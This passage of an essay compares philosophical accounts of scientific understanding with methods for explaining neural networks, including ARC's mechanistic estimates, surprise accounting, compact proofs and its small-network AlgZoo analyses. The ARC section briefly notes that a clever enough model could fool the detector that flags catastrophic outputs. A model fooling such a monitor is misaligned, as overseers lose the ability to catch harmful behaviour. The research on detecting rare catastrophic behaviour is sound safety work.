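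In the same abstract, Elgin requires understanding to be grounded in fact and responsive to evidence, so not every helpful falsehood qualifies. The droplet model meets this requirement because gravity makes a negligible difference near the breaking point. Strevens could accept everything said about the example so far, but he and Elgin would still disagree about what the physicist's understanding consists in. Strevens places it in the true claim that gravity makes no difference, while Elgin also places it in the false model, because people see the pattern by thinking with the model.

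Strevens's position assumes that we can separate the accurate parts of a model from the distorted ones, but *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models do not divide like this. If that is right, nobody can credit all the understanding such a model provides to its accurate parts. Those who think understanding requires truth also have to account for de Regt's observation, in *Scientific understanding*, that scientists have frequently gained understanding from theories and models that appear highly unrealistic or even fictional.

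Strevens and Elgin both require the neglected factor to be unimportant for the question at hand. This agreement matters more than their disagreement to someone explaining a neural network, who has to check that the factor is unimportant.

### The ideal gas law and its known errors

Philosophers on all sides use the ideal gas law as a test case. It states that

PV = NkT

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of particles, T the temperature above absolute zero, and k a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, complain that earlier writers confused the law with the assumptions that physicists use to derive it. The law relates quantities that anyone can measure on a whole gas and does not mention molecules. The important falsehood is in the derivation, which has four steps.

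1. Physicists start from the partition function, Z = Σ e^(−E/kT). This adds up all the states the gas could be in, giving less weight to states with a high energy E.
2. They assume that the particles do not interact. The sum then splits into N identical factors, one per particle. The number of states open to each particle grows in proportion to the volume, so Z = V^N f(T)^N / N!, where f(T) depends only on temperature.
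3. Taking logarithms gives ln Z = N ln V plus terms that do not contain V.
4. The pressure is kT times the rate at which ln Z changes with volume. That rate is N/V, so P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law.

The second step assumes that the particles do not interact, which is false of every gas. This assumption also conflicts with the rest of the theory, because particles that never interacted could not reach the equilibrium that gives a gas a definite temperature and pressure. But the derivation fails without it, because interactions replace the simple factor V^N with a sum over the positions of all the particles at once.

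This creates a problem for Kvanvig's position. "The particles do not interact" is central if "central" means that the derivation needs it, but not if the word refers to what the behaviour of a thin gas depends on, because the interactions hardly affect that behaviour. Anyone who defends a truth requirement on understanding has to adopt the second meaning and then find out what the behaviour depends on.

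Physicists can do this for gases. A more accurate equation, the virial expansion, adds corrections for the interactions:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

B stands for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for those among three, and so on. When the gas is thin, V is large, so the corrections almost vanish, leaving the ideal gas law. In a hypothetical example, B is −120 cubic centimetres for one mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ particles), and we ignore the later corrections.

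| Volume (cm³) | B/V | PV/NkT | How far the ideal gas law overstates the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | −0.005 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 2,400 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 600 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 25% |

People who think understanding requires truth can use these error limits in two ways. They can say that physicists understand the law through the virial expansion, which allows for interactions between molecules and explains why one can safely ignore them in a thin gas. They can also build the limits into the law itself. Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, argues that conditions such as validity limits help determine the content of an idealized hypothesis, so its idealizations do not make it false. On that view, "PV = NkT for thin gases, to within half a per cent" could be true.

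Doyle and colleagues reply that a small error in the law does not make the assumption behind it approximately true. Someone who says it is three o'clock at 3:01 is nearly right, but someone who says gas molecules don't interact is not, because the interactions are neither rare nor limited to a few molecules. The numbers in the table measure the error in the predicted pressure, not how far the assumption is from the truth.

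They also deny that the more accurate derivation gives better understanding. They define their position, non-factivism, by three conditions: an assumption is false, it provides understanding, and dropping it or using something more accurate would not improve that understanding. To test the last condition, they compare the two derivations on four benefits. They find that both explain the law, but the idealized one is easier to calculate with and has a better record of suggesting new models. They judge the two equal at showing which factors are irrelevant, because the virial expansion shows *why* interactions don't matter in a thin gas, while the idealized derivation makes it more obvious *that* they don't. The virial derivation also requires the number of particles and the volume to approach infinity while their ratio stays the same. They count this as an idealization, though some philosophers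 disagree.

Their most striking example is liquid helium. Physicists can model it as a gas of quantum particles that do not interact, which is not even roughly true of a liquid. The model implies that helium will change its state at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero. Real helium becomes a superfluid at 2.17 degrees, so the prediction is about 50% too high. But the model correctly predicts that a transition occurs, which Doyle and colleagues say does not follow from a more realistic starting point.

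Some of their other evidence is weaker. Moti Mizrahi, who defends the link with truth, points to the van der Waals equation:

(P + aN²/V²)(V − Nb) = NkT

In the van der Waals equation, the term with a accounts for attraction between molecules, and b for the space they take up. The equation describes gases over a wider range of conditions than the ideal gas law and explains why they depart from it. Doyle and colleagues object that the van der Waals equation is a different thing to understand, so a better account of it need not be a better account of the ideal law. That is logically correct, but most people who study the ideal law want to understand gases, and for them the van der Waals equation is an improvement. Doyle and colleagues add that scientists often use equations with constants fitted to measurements, such as the Redlich–Kwong equation, without going through the virial expansion.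 This shows that the equations are useful, but an engineer may use one without understanding the gas any better.

The example is evidence against the claim that every part of an account must be true, including the parts the reasoning depends on. It is much weaker evidence that accuracy is dispensable, because physicists who assume that molecules do not interact know that the assumption is false. Doyle and colleagues themselves hold that scientists accept the assumption for certain purposes but do not believe it. Someone who did believe it would calculate the same pressures for thin gases but could not explain why steam condenses into water. A customer who reads a simplified explanation of a bank's model is usually in that position, since nobody has told her which parts are false.

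### Evolution, germ theory and Boyle's law

Preetum Nakkiran gives evolution and germ theory as examples of non-quantitative understanding. Physicists can use another equation when the ideal gas law fails, but these two theories have no such equation. A person can understand that bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the resistant ones survive treatment and reproduce, without predicting how many will be resistant next year. If this counts as understanding, then understanding does not require numerical prediction.

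The best reply is that this is true, but people can still test such theories, often by counting. If germs cause infections in wounds, sterilising surgical instruments should make infections rarer. The theory gives only the direction of the change, but a surgeon can test it by counting infections before and after. A fall in infections would support the theory, even though the theory contains no numbers.

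Researchers also have less excuse for leaving explanations of learned models untested, because they can rerun a network with any change they like. Biologists accept indirect evidence partly because they cannot rerun the history of life with one species removed.

In the interview collected by Goldblum and colleagues, Nakkiran gives Boyle's law as another example. The law was not exactly correct, and nobody could justify it physically until much later, but it captured a real phenomenon and helped scientists develop later theories. Unlike germ theory, which described a mechanism without quantifying it, Boyle's law offered a numerical relationship with no mechanism to explain it. Both kinds of partial understanding were useful, and scientists refined both, so researchers who study networks could reasonably start from either.

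Nakkiran also counts network builders' intuitions as partial understanding. If they understood nothing, they would have no idea how a network would behave after they added a parameter, but they have strong and often successful expectations about many design choices. This resembles the ability that de Regt and Dieks describe. The evidence for it is again a record of results, which Galen did not have to support his confidence.

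### Understanding the model

These arguments can apply to learned models in two ways, depending on what someone wants to understand. A loan applicant or an auditor wants to understand the model itself, so the model corresponds to the gas and the explanation to the idealized theory. A scientist may instead want to use the model to understand the world, for instance to learn about lung disease from a network that reads X-rays. The network then corresponds to the theory, and an explanation of the network describes that theory.

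Páez is mainly concerned with understanding the model. He starts from Hempel's requirement that explanations be true. A true explanation of a decision requires access to its causes, and Páez holds that neural networks prevent this access, so that even someone who examined the training data and all the parameters could not trace a particular success or failure to causal paths inside the network. He therefore proposes that researchers stop looking for explanations in the traditional sense and aim for understanding, which does not have to be factive.

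The premise is too strong, because the researchers in the Dallas example did trace at least part of one decision. Páez also mentions the randomness in training, but a trained network is a fixed mathematical function. A complete causal account of a large network would still be too long for anyone to grasp, but true explanations of limited scope are possible.

Páez compares a surrogate to an underground railway map, which changes the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels so that passengers can read it, but must still show the right lines, stations and connections. Páez argues that surrogates should likewise be "as faithful to the original model as possible" and that their intended users should be able to understand them. Their limits should also be fully disclosed, because users have to know where a surrogate is reliable and where it fails.

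Páez therefore opposes dropping accuracy to make explanations more accessible. He also rejects explanations that only describe which inputs go with which outputs. Such patterns may hold in past data but fail in new data, and a user who knows nothing about the mechanism cannot tell when this will happen. His account is pragmatic because how closely an explanation must fit the model depends on its audience and purpose.

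In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Will Fleisher (2022) develops the comparison between surrogates and idealized scientific models. He answers the objection that surrogates merely rationalize a model's decisions because they work in a completely different way from the model, a worry close to Rudin's argument that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere. Fleisher replies that idealized scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, yet scientists gain real understanding from them. A mismatch between a surrogate and the model it explains is therefore not enough reason to reject the surrogate.

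The reply answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that any given surrogate resembles the ideal gas law. Physicists can calculate how the law's error grows as the gas becomes denser, whereas the user of a surrogate often has only an average score. Burger found that such an average can hide poor results near the points the surrogate is meant to explain. A surrogate is comparable to the gas law only if it comes with something like the table of errors above, including the conditions under which it fails.

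Ayonrinde and Jaburi are much stricter about idealization. They require explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside networks, to refer to things that are really there. They use the term "epistemic" for explanations that use idealizations to make something easier to grasp. They allow that these can provide useful rules of thumb, but do not count them as valid explanations in this field. In their account, every network that has learned to generalise contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. They require a valid explanation to match this ur-explanation step by step, a property they call explanatory faithfulness.

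Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how closely an explanation should match the model depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a critical system is safe takes more precision than roughly steering a model. They endorse the maxim that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and under a given measure of it. An explanation at the highest precision would include a lot of noise.

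Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow coarse accounts but not the kind of pretence that the gas derivation depends on. Their tolerance for coarse accounts resembles Elgin's claim that too much detail hides patterns, though Elgin distinguishes between omitting something and distorting it. Their rule has a practical advantage for auditors, who can add to a true but incomplete account later but would first have to learn which parts of an idealized account to discard.

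People may not be able to follow this rule for a whole language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say their programme depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. Nakkiran expects understandable structure to be limited, and doubts that anyone will ever hand-write a program that performs nearly as well as the strongest language models. If Nakkiran is right, no account of a whole model can be both fully faithful and understandable. Explainers would have to choose between true accounts of small parts and idealized accounts of the whole, and Elgin's arguments would matter more than they do for a network that people can fully analyze.

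### Understanding the world through the model

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network is a lack of evidence linking the network to the phenomenon, rather than the network's complexity or opacity. Scientists who know little about a network's internal workings can still gain understanding from it if independent research supports the connection between what the network responds to and what it predicts. Without that support, knowing more about the network does not help much.

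Sullivan argues that people can use a model nobody has explained to understand a phenomenon, with the help of outside evidence. Because the argument is about understanding the phenomenon rather than the model, it does not refute the accuracy-first view. It does not show, for example, that an applicant who wants to know why the bank's model refused her can do without an accurate account of that model.

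Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (June 2026) that a faithful explanation of a reliable model is not enough to justify a claim about how the phenomenon being modeled works, even if the faithfulness and reliability are both perfect. By a reliable model, they mean one whose predictions match what happens in the world.

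Their first case comes from networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect a viral infection on chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images from the same sources as the training data. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The researchers confirmed the reliance on markers by swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image, which changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers helped to predict the diagnosis because the positive and negative images had come from different sources. When the researchers tested the networks on images from new hospitals, performance fell by about half.

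The heat maps in this example were faithful, but they did not show that a marker was a worse reason than a shadow on the lung. To see that, the researchers needed to know what radiologists look for and where the images had come from. A reader would have learned something true and important about the networks from the maps, but would have been misled by taking them as evidence about the disease.

Testing on more hospitals exposed the markers, but it would not expose every such shortcut. Oh and Jin consider a network that relies on how patients are positioned for the X-ray. Suppose that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can reach. A network that relies on position and one that relies on signs of disease will then make the same predictions on all the available data, so no test of reliability can tell them apart. To distinguish them,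 researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, and they would need prior knowledge about the disease to create that case or know where to look for it.

The last case involves no shortcut. Two networks match the phenomenon on every possible input. One goes through the same steps as the phenomenon, and the other reaches the same results by different steps. Each network has a perfectly faithful explanation, but only the first network's explanation describes how the phenomenon works. A scientist who had the first network would believe something true only by luck, because the second would have given her equally good grounds for a false belief.

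Building causal assumptions into the network does not refute the argument. A faithful explanation may then describe the real structure of the phenomenon, but only because the scientists built that structure into the network. Below the level of detail they specified, the network can still work differently from the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin's conclusion is more secure for mechanisms than for counterfactual relations (what would happen if something were different), which they also count as structure. If "every possible input" covers deliberate changes to the phenomenon, a perfectly matching network correctly predicts what would happen after those changes, although it would not establish the steps in between. No real network is guaranteed to match this well, so the point does not justify current practice.

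According to Oh and Jin, a faithful description of a reliable model can provide a hypothesis about how the phenomenon might work, but even this hypothesis needs support from existing theory, similar systems whose structure is known, or a possible test. They do not specify what would count as good support.

The result limits how much fidelity helps scientists, but not how much it helps people whose questions are about the model. If a bank's model lowers scores for applicants from a certain district, a faithful explanation will show this to a refused applicant, whether or not people in that district are worse at repaying loans. She can contest the decision on that basis. To find out whether the district is related to repayment, the bank has to study borrowers.

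## Mathematical theories that treat an explanation as a numerical estimate

Physicists can calculate how inaccurate the ideal gas law will be at a given density. Nobody can do anything comparable for a large neural network, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to make it possible. ARC mainly worries that a model might behave catastrophically on so few inputs that no test ever includes one, so it wants to work out the probability of such behavior from the model's structure.

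With this aim, ARC defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of a model's loss. Such an estimate can be very crude. For example, if a model has to pick one of ten numbers, "it will be right 10% of the time" is a mechanistic estimate that anyone can make before looking inside the model. ARC therefore needs to tell good explanations from bad ones, and it has two ways to do so.

### Deducing an average instead of sampling it

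People usually find a model's average output by sampling, which means running the model on randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. A mechanistic estimate is instead deduced from how the model is built. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a tiny circuit with three inputs, each on half the time. One gate is on when the first and second inputs are both on, and another is on when the second and third are both on. The output is on when both gates are on.

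Each gate is on a quarter of the time, so someone who treats the gates as independent will estimate that the output is on 1/16 of the time. But the gates share the second input, so the output is on exactly when all three inputs are, which is 1/8 of the time. Pointing out the shared input corrects the estimate without running the circuit and explains why the answer is 1/8, whereas a thousand random runs would give roughly 1/8 without the explanation.

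The two methods can give very different estimates from the same evidence. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which gives about a million possible combinations, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. ARC's estimator should return 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has no structural evidence that the other combinations behave like those 100. If the model always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, but the estimator may not return 1 until it is given such an explanation.

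ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Michael Winer, one of its researchers, described the working rule in June 2026 as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, in the model or any part of it. ARC allows an estimator to choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion about the rest. Since ARC defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, its definition of explanation is no more precise than this rule.

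ARC's example of what structure can save involves a program that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose that someone studies the program and finds that it raises the alarm only when three conditions all hold. Suppose also that the conditions are independent and that each holds for one input in a million. The probability of an alarm is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this figure by waiting for alarms would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million samples, or 3 million in all. These sample counts are order-of-magnitude estimates, since a million samples would contain only about one example of each condition.

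The saving depends entirely on the claim of independence. If one input in a trillion triggered all three conditions at once, the true probability of an alarm would be about 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate, and 3 million samples would almost certainly not include such an input. The claim would therefore have to come from an analysis of the model. Although the claim fits in one plain sentence, an error in it could be disastrous.

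### Accuracy for a given amount of computing

ARC's more practical measure is the squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation. The baseline to beat is sampling. Averaging N random runs of a model M gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of M's output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so a smaller ε means more runs and a smaller error.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least this well. In its first version, it states that every type of network has an estimator G, and that for any parameters θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ itself, for which G meets three conditions:

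1. It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the model.
2. Its error satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)], where E and Var are the mean and variance over random inputs x.
3. It is mechanistic.

For a model that answers yes and no about equally often, the variance is 0.25. With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the model, and its squared error can be at most 0.000025, which is an error of 0.005.

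The case for the conjecture is that any surprising average must have a cause. Suppose that a circuit has 100 inputs and a rough analysis gives an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a gap too large to be chance. Perhaps several gates share inputs, as in the small circuit above, and the explanation can include this. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for the 49%, but an estimator that is told which inputs matter can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. An estimate from 1,024 random runs would typically be off by about 0.016.

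ARC aims only to match sampling on models in general, because some have little structure to exploit. It expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

So far the evidence comes mainly from untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with random parameters. They estimate a network's average output by starting from the known distribution of its inputs and calculating the means, variances, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations one layer at a time. They compare this with solving an integral by formula instead of by trying random points. For a network n neurons wide and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and their best method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers networks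 of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions (the simple operations applied at each neuron), and applies only when ε is small enough.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events, sometimes estimating probabilities to within 30% when they were 100 times too small for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation. It often ran slower than sampling, though, because the team had not tuned it for the hardware.

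The method does not apply directly to trained networks. Complicated statistical patterns that are negligible in a random network can become important after training, and the method would have to be given the ones to track. ARC has yet to match sampling on a trained network of only 432 parameters.

### An explanation that only states the answer

ARC points out a flaw in the first version of the principle. The explanation π could be a single number, the model's average output. The estimator would return that number almost at once, with no error, but nobody would have learned anything about the model.

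ARC's repair is to ask many questions instead of one. The model now takes two inputs, a context c and the remaining input x, and the estimator has to give the average output for a context chosen at random. Whoever writes the explanation does not know which context will come up. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

where the subscripts show whether the average is over contexts or over the remaining inputs.

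For a bank's model, c could be an applicant's income and debts, and x everything else on the form. Knowing the average score of all applicants would then help little. If there were only a few contexts, an explanation could list the answer for each one. But 40 yes-or-no facts give about a trillion contexts, far more than an explanation the size of a billion-parameter network could list.

The same fix applies beyond ARC's theory. An explainer can match a single number without understanding where it came from, so a fidelity score is better evidence of understanding when it covers questions the explainer could not prepare for.

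But the condition limits only the average error across contexts, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong in a few of them. ARC says it cannot demand accuracy in every context, because a context might be a program for the model to run, and an explanation written beforehand could contain nothing about that program. ARC wants a guarantee that the estimates are accurate on average, but it does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true.

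The theory is also little help to someone asking about one decision. If c is an applicant's entire form, nothing is left to average over, and running the model once gives the exact score. ARC hopes eventually to detect when a model gets a good result on a particular input for the wrong reasons, which is closer to what a refused applicant might want to know. Winer says nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

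### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's second yardstick is surprise accounting, which it uses to decide whether it fully understands a model. Information theorists measure surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth one bit and ten heads in a row are worth ten. The rule in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is:

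total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts everything the explainer had to look up in the model that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the model's behaviour still seems given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. With no explanation, each of these results is as surprising as a coin landing heads, or one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An explanation can start with the last gate, an OR, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Specifying this takes one bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

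| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is matched by an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Swapping ANDs and ORs in this way, together with the pattern of NOT gates, makes the bottom half of the circuit the opposite of the top half, so the circuit computes "A or not A", which is always true.

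This yardstick addresses a weakness of the agreement rate and FVE, both of which give a perfect score to a complete list of a model's operations. A list of all 256 results would predict the circuit's behaviour perfectly, but it would take 256 bits and so explain nothing. ARC still accepts a lookup table as the best explanation if a network has memorised unrelated facts and no other account of it has a lower total.

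ARC considers a model fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. For example, picking the best of about a million candidates takes 20 bits. If the total surprise under an explanation of the chosen model is also 20 bits, the selection accounts for everything surprising about the model, and there is no reason to look for a better explanation. ARC regards this standard as harder to meet than matching sampling and now spends less effort on it.

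Noticing the pattern of NOT gates (third row of the table) lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit, so it looked almost worthless, but the solution depended on it. Keeping only the accounts that improve a score risks discarding such observations, so researchers need room to pursue an idea before there is numerical evidence for it.

### Proofs built on an account of the mechanism

A proof gives more certainty than an estimate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove how well it performs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the possible sequences.

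The researchers first worked out the mechanism by standard methods. The network gives each number a weight that grows steeply with the number's size, ignores the order of the numbers, and copies the ones with the most weight to the output. The researchers then turned this account into proofs that a model's task accuracy is at least a certain figure. They measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic was needed to carry it out.

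The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences and uses no understanding of how the model works. A shorter one relies on a theorem that if a network of this type is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in them, it is also right on the more varied sequences related to them. The shortest proofs use the whole account of the mechanism and replace parts of the calculation with approximations.

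| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven minimum accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simple sequences only | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many numbers one would still have to read off the model to describe its behaviour if the proof's claims about the model's structure are right. The researchers take a higher count to mean that the proof relies less on understanding.

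The researchers hoped that understanding the mechanism better would give a proof that was both shorter and tighter, meaning closer to the true accuracy. The results support this only in part. Across 102 proof strategies, the shorter proofs used more understanding but generally gave weaker guarantees. Understanding did help when proof length stayed about the same. One refinement, based on knowing which parts of the calculation barely vary, raised the accuracy guaranteed by the shortest type of proof from 34.9% to 70.2%. The guarantees were also tighter for models that fitted the researchers' approximation more closely, although for the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit explained only about 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

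Much of the accuracy is lost because a proof has to assume that anything the researchers did not understand is as harmful as it could possibly be. For example, if 100 errors of 0.01 are equally likely to be positive or negative, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. A largely correct account of a model that is right 99.9% of the time may therefore guarantee an accuracy of only 70%.

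ARC, which supported this work, concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It prefers to assume that a network has no hidden structure until someone points some out, much as mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros although nobody has proved it. ARC applied this approach to the same type of model, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums did. However, someone may later find structure that overturns such an estimate.

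The description "It gives more weight to larger numbers and copies them" is true of these networks and easy to understand, and the researchers had it before they proved anything. But it does not settle what happens when one 11 competes with three 10s. In these models, raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4 on average, so the 11 narrowly outweighs the three 10s together. If the factor were 2, the 10s would outweigh the 11 and the model would probably give the wrong answer, although the description would still be true. Readers can get the general idea without knowing the factor, but they need it to predict close cases.

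### Explanations for an algorithm to read

ARC's explanations are meant for an algorithm, which uses them to calculate estimates, and its term "understanding" does not refer to human understanding. ARC expects an explanation of a neural network to be written in a formal language and to be as large as the network, and it accepts that the explanation "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural network" itself. According to the published summary of *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the matching sampling principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. ARC has since described its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

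ARC's theory therefore reasonably requires numerical accuracy from explanations that an algorithm uses to make estimates. A clear but approximate paragraph would not help an algorithm estimate a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. This does not show that a paragraph written for a person must be as accurate, because the person usually has a different purpose. The theory does not support the accessibility view either, because it does not address what people can understand.

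If ARC's standard applied to every explanation, nobody could explain a large language model today. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an example in *Returning to ARC*. He could measure how often it solved randomly generated mathematics problems, but could not predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, so anyone who withheld all plain-language explanations until the mathematics was ready would probably wait too long.

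ARC's scheme relies on a detector, perhaps built from language models, to decide which outputs are catastrophic, because the term has no mathematical definition. Even a successful estimate would therefore give only the probability that the detector flags an output, and ARC acknowledges that a clever enough model could fool the detector.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect this gap between numbers and meaning to persist. They predict a theory called learning mechanics, which would describe how networks train as physics describes how objects move. One of their examples involves the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and the batch size, which is the number of training examples used for each adjustment. Doubling both and making half as many adjustments often leaves the course of training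 nearly unchanged. Engineers can test this rule and use it to save time, but it doesn't explain why a network mistook a dog for a cat.

They think such a theory will work at too low a level to settle on its own what a network's calculations mean, because concepts like "dog" resist mathematical definition. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by the brightness of each pixel, and they note that people invented deep learning because of this difficulty. Research on the mechanisms inside trained networks can address such questions, but they describe it as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgment. They compare this research to biology, and learning mechanics to physics.

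This is a forecast based on an analogy, and it concerns theories of training in general, not explanations of one model. It still counts against the idea that enough quantitative theory would make plain-language accounts unnecessary. Unlike ARC, Simon and colleagues also want their theory to be simple and intuitive for people, and they are willing to give up detail for insight.

They expect the two kinds of research to help each other. For example, many researchers assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and a mathematical theory could establish when that is true. Theorists have already benefited from the work of researchers who took apart networks trained on arithmetic. Those researchers found that the networks represented numbers as waves, and theorists then set out to derive why training produces this representation.

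## Complete analyses of very small networks

In a small enough network, researchers can follow every step of the calculation and check whether a readable explanation of it matches measurements. ARC thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and described its attempts to explain three of them.

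These three networks take a list of random numbers, one at a time, and must output the position of the second-largest. After each number, every neuron computes a new value from that number and the neurons' previous values, and any negative result becomes zero. At the end of the list, the network scores each position and outputs the one with the highest score.

| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Task accuracy | Task accuracy of a version built by hand | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
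|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About as efficient |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) | No adequate estimate |

### Ten parameters and one error in 13,000

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The version that ARC built by hand is the easiest to follow. Call its neurons A and B, the first number x and the second y. After reading x, the neurons have the values

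A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, −x)

and after reading y they have the values

A = max(0, y − x) and B = max(0, x − y)

The first position's score is A − B and the second's is B − A. If the numbers are 5 and then 3, the network ends with A = 0 and B = 2. The second position has the higher score, 2 to −2, which is correct because 3 is smaller.

The trained network's parameters have the same pattern of signs but less tidy values. Its second score exceeds its first by ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are on. There are six cases. In four of them, only one neuron is on, and the difference between a and b favours the right answer, whichever is larger. In the other two, x and y are close together and both neurons are on, so the network is reliable only if a and b are almost equal. ARC found that they are equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

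This small mismatch determines the error rate. If we plot every pair (x, y) as a point on a plane, the pairs in which x equals y form a diagonal line through the origin. A perfect network would switch its answer exactly on that line. The trained network switches on a line that is tilted away from the diagonal by half of 1/2,048 of a radian on each side of the origin. It gives the wrong answer for the pairs in between, which fill a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero, so every direction from the origin is equally likely, and a full circle is 2π radians:

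error rate ≈ (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes only a few operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to give an equally precise estimate.

In ARC's surprise accounting, the total comes to about 40 bits.

| What ARC checked in the network | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of four parameters is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
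| Whether a or b is larger, in each of the four cases with one neuron on | 4 |
| That a and b agree to one part in 2¹¹, in each of the two cases with both neurons on | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, since training probably had to tune a and b to be almost equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands this network, though it did not calculate the amount of optimization separately.

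"The network subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign" is a good plain-language description of all this, and measurements support it. But it leaves out how closely a and b match, which more than half of the 40 bits concern. If a and b differed by one part in ten instead of one in 2,048, the description would be just as natural, but the network would get about one in 60 pairs wrong.

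### Why the explanation of 432 parameters is incomplete

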